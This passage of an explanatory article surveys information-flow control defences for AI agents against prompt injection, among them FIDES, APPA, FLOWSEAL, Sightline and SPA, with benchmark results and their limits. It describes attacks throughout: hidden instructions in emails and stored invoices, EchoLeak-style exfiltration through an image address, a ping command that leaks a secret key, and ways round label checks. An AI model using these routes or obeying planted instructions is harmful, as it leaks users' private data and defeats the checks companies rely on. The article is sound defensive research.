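CaMeL's planning model also has to write its program before the agent has read the data. Zhou and colleagues let an agent write further programs as results come in. They use the type checker of the programming language Haskell to reject any program that could break a rule. In one example, a tool that adds entries to a bibliography accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only a lookup in an approved database can create such values. The agent can sort and filter the entries freely, but it can't add one it made up. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completed more tasks than CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, across a range of models and attacks.

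### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that hides data from the planning model only when necessary. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the context's label. If adding the result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model might therefore receive an email's arrival time but not its text.

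For many tasks, the model can pass the variable to the next tool without knowing its contents. Other tasks depend on the contents. If a manager asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, FIDES works as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores their text in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads the variable and reports whether it contains a meeting request. The software restricts its answer to yes or no.
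3. The planning model reads this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model doesn't see.
5. The calendar tool receives that variable and creates the entry.

A malicious email can still cause a false appointment. But a yes or no carries only one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which leaves little room for an instruction to do something else. FIDES records each answer's type along with its label, so a policy can allow an action that depends on an outsider's yes or no but forbid one that depends on an outsider's free text.

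Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Developers can therefore use FIDES in their own agents. Microsoft's documentation lists "user-identity" as a confidentiality label alongside public and private.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. In an attack run, the benchmark places an injection in data the agent will read, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and an attack that names the tools the agent should misuse. The table gives the number of successful injections, excluding those the benchmark wrongly counted as successful, and the share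 of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks stopped every attack, even with an ordinary agent, but they reduced that agent's average task completion rate across the four settings from 84 to 42 percent. Hiding data in variables raised the average to 50 percent. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES had a completion rate 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's with checks on and 6.3 points lower with checks off.

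Some failures are intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which would let whoever wrote the file decide on a payment. Some successes were lucky. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never read the transaction's hidden description and judged by the amount alone, which happened to give the right result.

### Labels that spread

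Labels only get stricter, so an agent that works for long enough may end up unable to do anything. For example, an assistant could be barred from writing to anyone after a morning of reading mail and personnel files. Researchers call this label creep, and it is the main objection to information-flow control.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks, without a language model, to find out how much a company can gain by dividing work among several agents. Each agent kept the strictest label it had encountered, and the researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

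Agents that could talk to each other directly did better than agents that passed everything through a coordinator, because the coordinator picked up sensitive labels and spread them. When 4 of a task's 20 tool calls were sensitive, using a coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points. However, the number of direct links to monitor grows quickly, since *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which is 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

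Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread in every arrangement. The example firm could use one agent only for the personnel system. But no arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to loosen labels, which security engineers call declassification or controlled release.

### Disposable branches and single-use approvals

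*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps an agent continue after a check has failed. When the software refuses a tool call, it also sends the agent a list of permitted steps that would make the call acceptable. These might include completing an earlier step in a procedure, removing sensitive details with an approved program, or asking for approval.

The agent can also use a temporary copy of itself for risky reading. Suppose a support agent has to read a public web page before updating the firm's database. Reading the page directly would make its context untrusted and block the update, so it starts a copy to read the page instead. The copy inherits the original's label and may return only values in a predefined format, such as a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The software then discards the copy's conversation, along with any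 hidden instruction in it.

A malicious page can still make the copy return the wrong severity level. The software checks only that the answer has the permitted form, so the company has to decide whether to treat the value as trusted. A value from a short list can also reveal a little confidential information.

If the agent needs an exception, APPA can request approval from a person, a fixed rule or another model. The approval covers one exact tool call and leaves the labels unchanged.

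APPA checks each call against the label the context would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in a single operation. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A check on the existing context would find nothing confidential and allow the call, but APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call. When APPA allows a call, it checks the actual result before adding it to the context, in case the tool returned something unexpected.

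Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 44 tasks from two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of their tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent of the longer office tasks, compared with 35 percent without the suggested remedies and 56.5 percent without disposable branches. No attack succeeded in those two versions either, so the recovery features helped the agent complete tasks but were not needed to stop the attacks.

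### A model that decides what may leave

FLOWSEAL, a system that Shim and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a language model to control the release of private data. It protects against people who get an assistant to reveal it through ordinary requests. In one scenario, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants it. She creates a shared page with a blank section and asks the agent to add its professional notes. Because this looks like teamwork, the agent doesn't ask for the man's consent. In another attack, she lists true and false statements about him and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which leaves her with the true ones.

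FLOWSEAL labels each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the agent has read private records and the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and returns either "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so a misleading request can't influence it directly.

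The shared-page attack extracted 52.2 percent of the private items from an agent with detailed instructions to verify identities and obtain consent. With FLOWSEAL, it extracted 0.5 percent, and leakage across all eight attacks was between 0 and 3.3 percent. The agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL. With the best of the five other defences, it completed 75.9 percent but leaked 31.8 percent of the private items in the shared-page attack.

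These results depend heavily on the model that approves each release. When Shim and colleagues set the software to block everything that would have gone to this model, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they set it to allow everything instead, leakage in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9 percent. FLOWSEAL also withholds data it should share. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it passed on only 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with 61 to 85.6 percent for other defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

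Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, arguing that newer models resist it better and that other tools can filter it. The low leakage figures therefore don't apply to attacks like EchoLeak. The releasing model may also be vulnerable, because it reads text written by the agent, and an injection that controls the agent could put instructions in that text.

### Estimating which inputs an output used

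Another way to limit label creep is to drop the labels of inputs that had no effect on the output. If an assistant reads ten documents and takes its answer from one, the other nine labels are unnecessary. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) estimates which inputs mattered by measuring the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

A model can attend closely to a passage without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. Xu and colleagues prove that a passage can also decide the answer when the model attends to it very little, so no attention threshold can rule out mistakes. They instead choose a threshold that keeps the average share of missed influences below a set limit.

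In a test on 120 steps taken by an AgentDojo agent under attack, Sightline removed 50 percent of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 percent of the real influences, within the 5 percent limit. Sightline and an integrity check together blocked all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack.

The method takes less than a quarter of a second per model call. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't offer, but an open model can process the same text instead. In the researchers' tests, these substitutes were nearly as accurate on average.

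The limit on missed influences holds only if the calls in use resemble those that Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold. An attacker will look for unusual text that affects the output while drawing little attention, and AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to do that. A wrongly dropped label could also allow the kind of transfer that information-flow control exists to prevent. Such estimates would therefore be safer to use for internal messages than for payments or mail to outsiders.

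### An invoice on Monday and a payment on Tuesday

Labels also have to persist from one request to the next. Suppose the assistant retrieves a supplier's invoice on Monday and stores it. On Tuesday, a manager asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If an attacker has altered the invoice, a hidden instruction could change Tuesday's plan. Even without a hidden instruction, a false account number could end up in a correctly planned payment.

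Girrens and Wang built SPA for this problem. For each request, a planning model writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step. The model receives a description of each stored result, such as "invoice from Acme", but not the contents. Before anything runs, a checker calculates the label of every value in the plan. Monday's invoice keeps its original label, so a payment tool that requires trusted data will reject the account number.

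The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| One request per task | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests per task | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests per task | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

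Planning everything in advance stopped nearly all the attacks even without the label checks. In the single-request test, adding the checks stopped the remaining four of 949 attacks but cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. With several requests, two of the attacks counted as successful came from plans that the checker had rejected, so they were probably scoring errors.

The test probably understates the value of the labels, so this trade may not be as poor as it looks. AgentDojo's attack mainly tries to make the agent take extra steps, which a fixed plan prevents even without labels. Labels matter more when an otherwise correct plan uses a false account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack hardly tests malicious data that stays in storage until a later request.

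With label checks on, later requests still retrieved an earlier result in 89.9 percent of the cases where it was available. But when the checker rejects a plan, SPA ends the request and doesn't tell the planning model why, so that the model can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. Users would find this much more frustrating than APPA's list of remedies. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost usefulness by setting separate requirements for each input to a tool. A payment tool, for example, could accept an untrusted reference text but not an untrusted account number.

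### What the proofs assume

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't flow directly to where an outsider can see it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent orders a special meal from an outside caterer only if an employee's file mentions diabetes. The order might contain nothing from the file, but its arrival reveals the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues consider a guarantee against such inferences too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential. SPA's checker covers this case by applying the file's label to every step that depends on the diagnosis.

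The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A company could take labels from file permissions and the sensitivity labels in its office software, but it would also copy any mistakes in them. APPA can start with unlabelled tools. It treats their results as unknown and blocks a call that depends on the missing label, unless an approved program can supply one.

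*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes what else a company has to trust, including the policy and the software that enforces it. That software must check every security-relevant action. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. A hidden instruction could make the agent run `ping` on a computer name that contained a secret key, and looking up that name would send the key to the attacker.

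Data can also leave through the assistant's answer. FIDES normally treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, although developers can add a check on answers. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the answer. A check that counted only the user as a recipient would have allowed this, because the user was entitled to see the data. The check also has to count the server in the image's address as a recipient.

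Even if everything is labelled and checked, the policy may omit a rule that the company needs. When Kravchenko and colleagues set up FIDES for comparison on their longer office tasks, between 26 and 35 percent of attacks succeeded. Their FIDES policies didn't include the benchmark's rules on exact recipients, the order of steps or outside approval. The result shows how much protection a company can lose by leaving rules out, rather than that FIDES is weaker than APPA.

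### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so researchers have to add their own. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels they gave FIDES therefore covered every place an attack could come from, which no company knows for its own systems. Their result of zero successful attacks shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often attacks would succeed with a company's own labels.

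The benchmark's fixed attacks have also become too easy for current models to resist. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models resisted its injections without any defence, so a good result would have proved little. They also wanted longer tasks, in which an agent has more work to do after reading untrusted text. In half of their runs, they encouraged the agents to follow instructions embedded in documents, which is a better test of software meant to work even when the model has been fooled.

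The 1,320 runs without a successful attack were repetitions of only 44 tasks. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 0.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If only the number of different tasks counts, it could be as high as 6.6 percent. An attacker who understands information-flow control would also probably spend little time persuading the model and instead look for a field with the wrong label or a tool that nobody had listed as a way for data to leave. These benchmarks test for neither.
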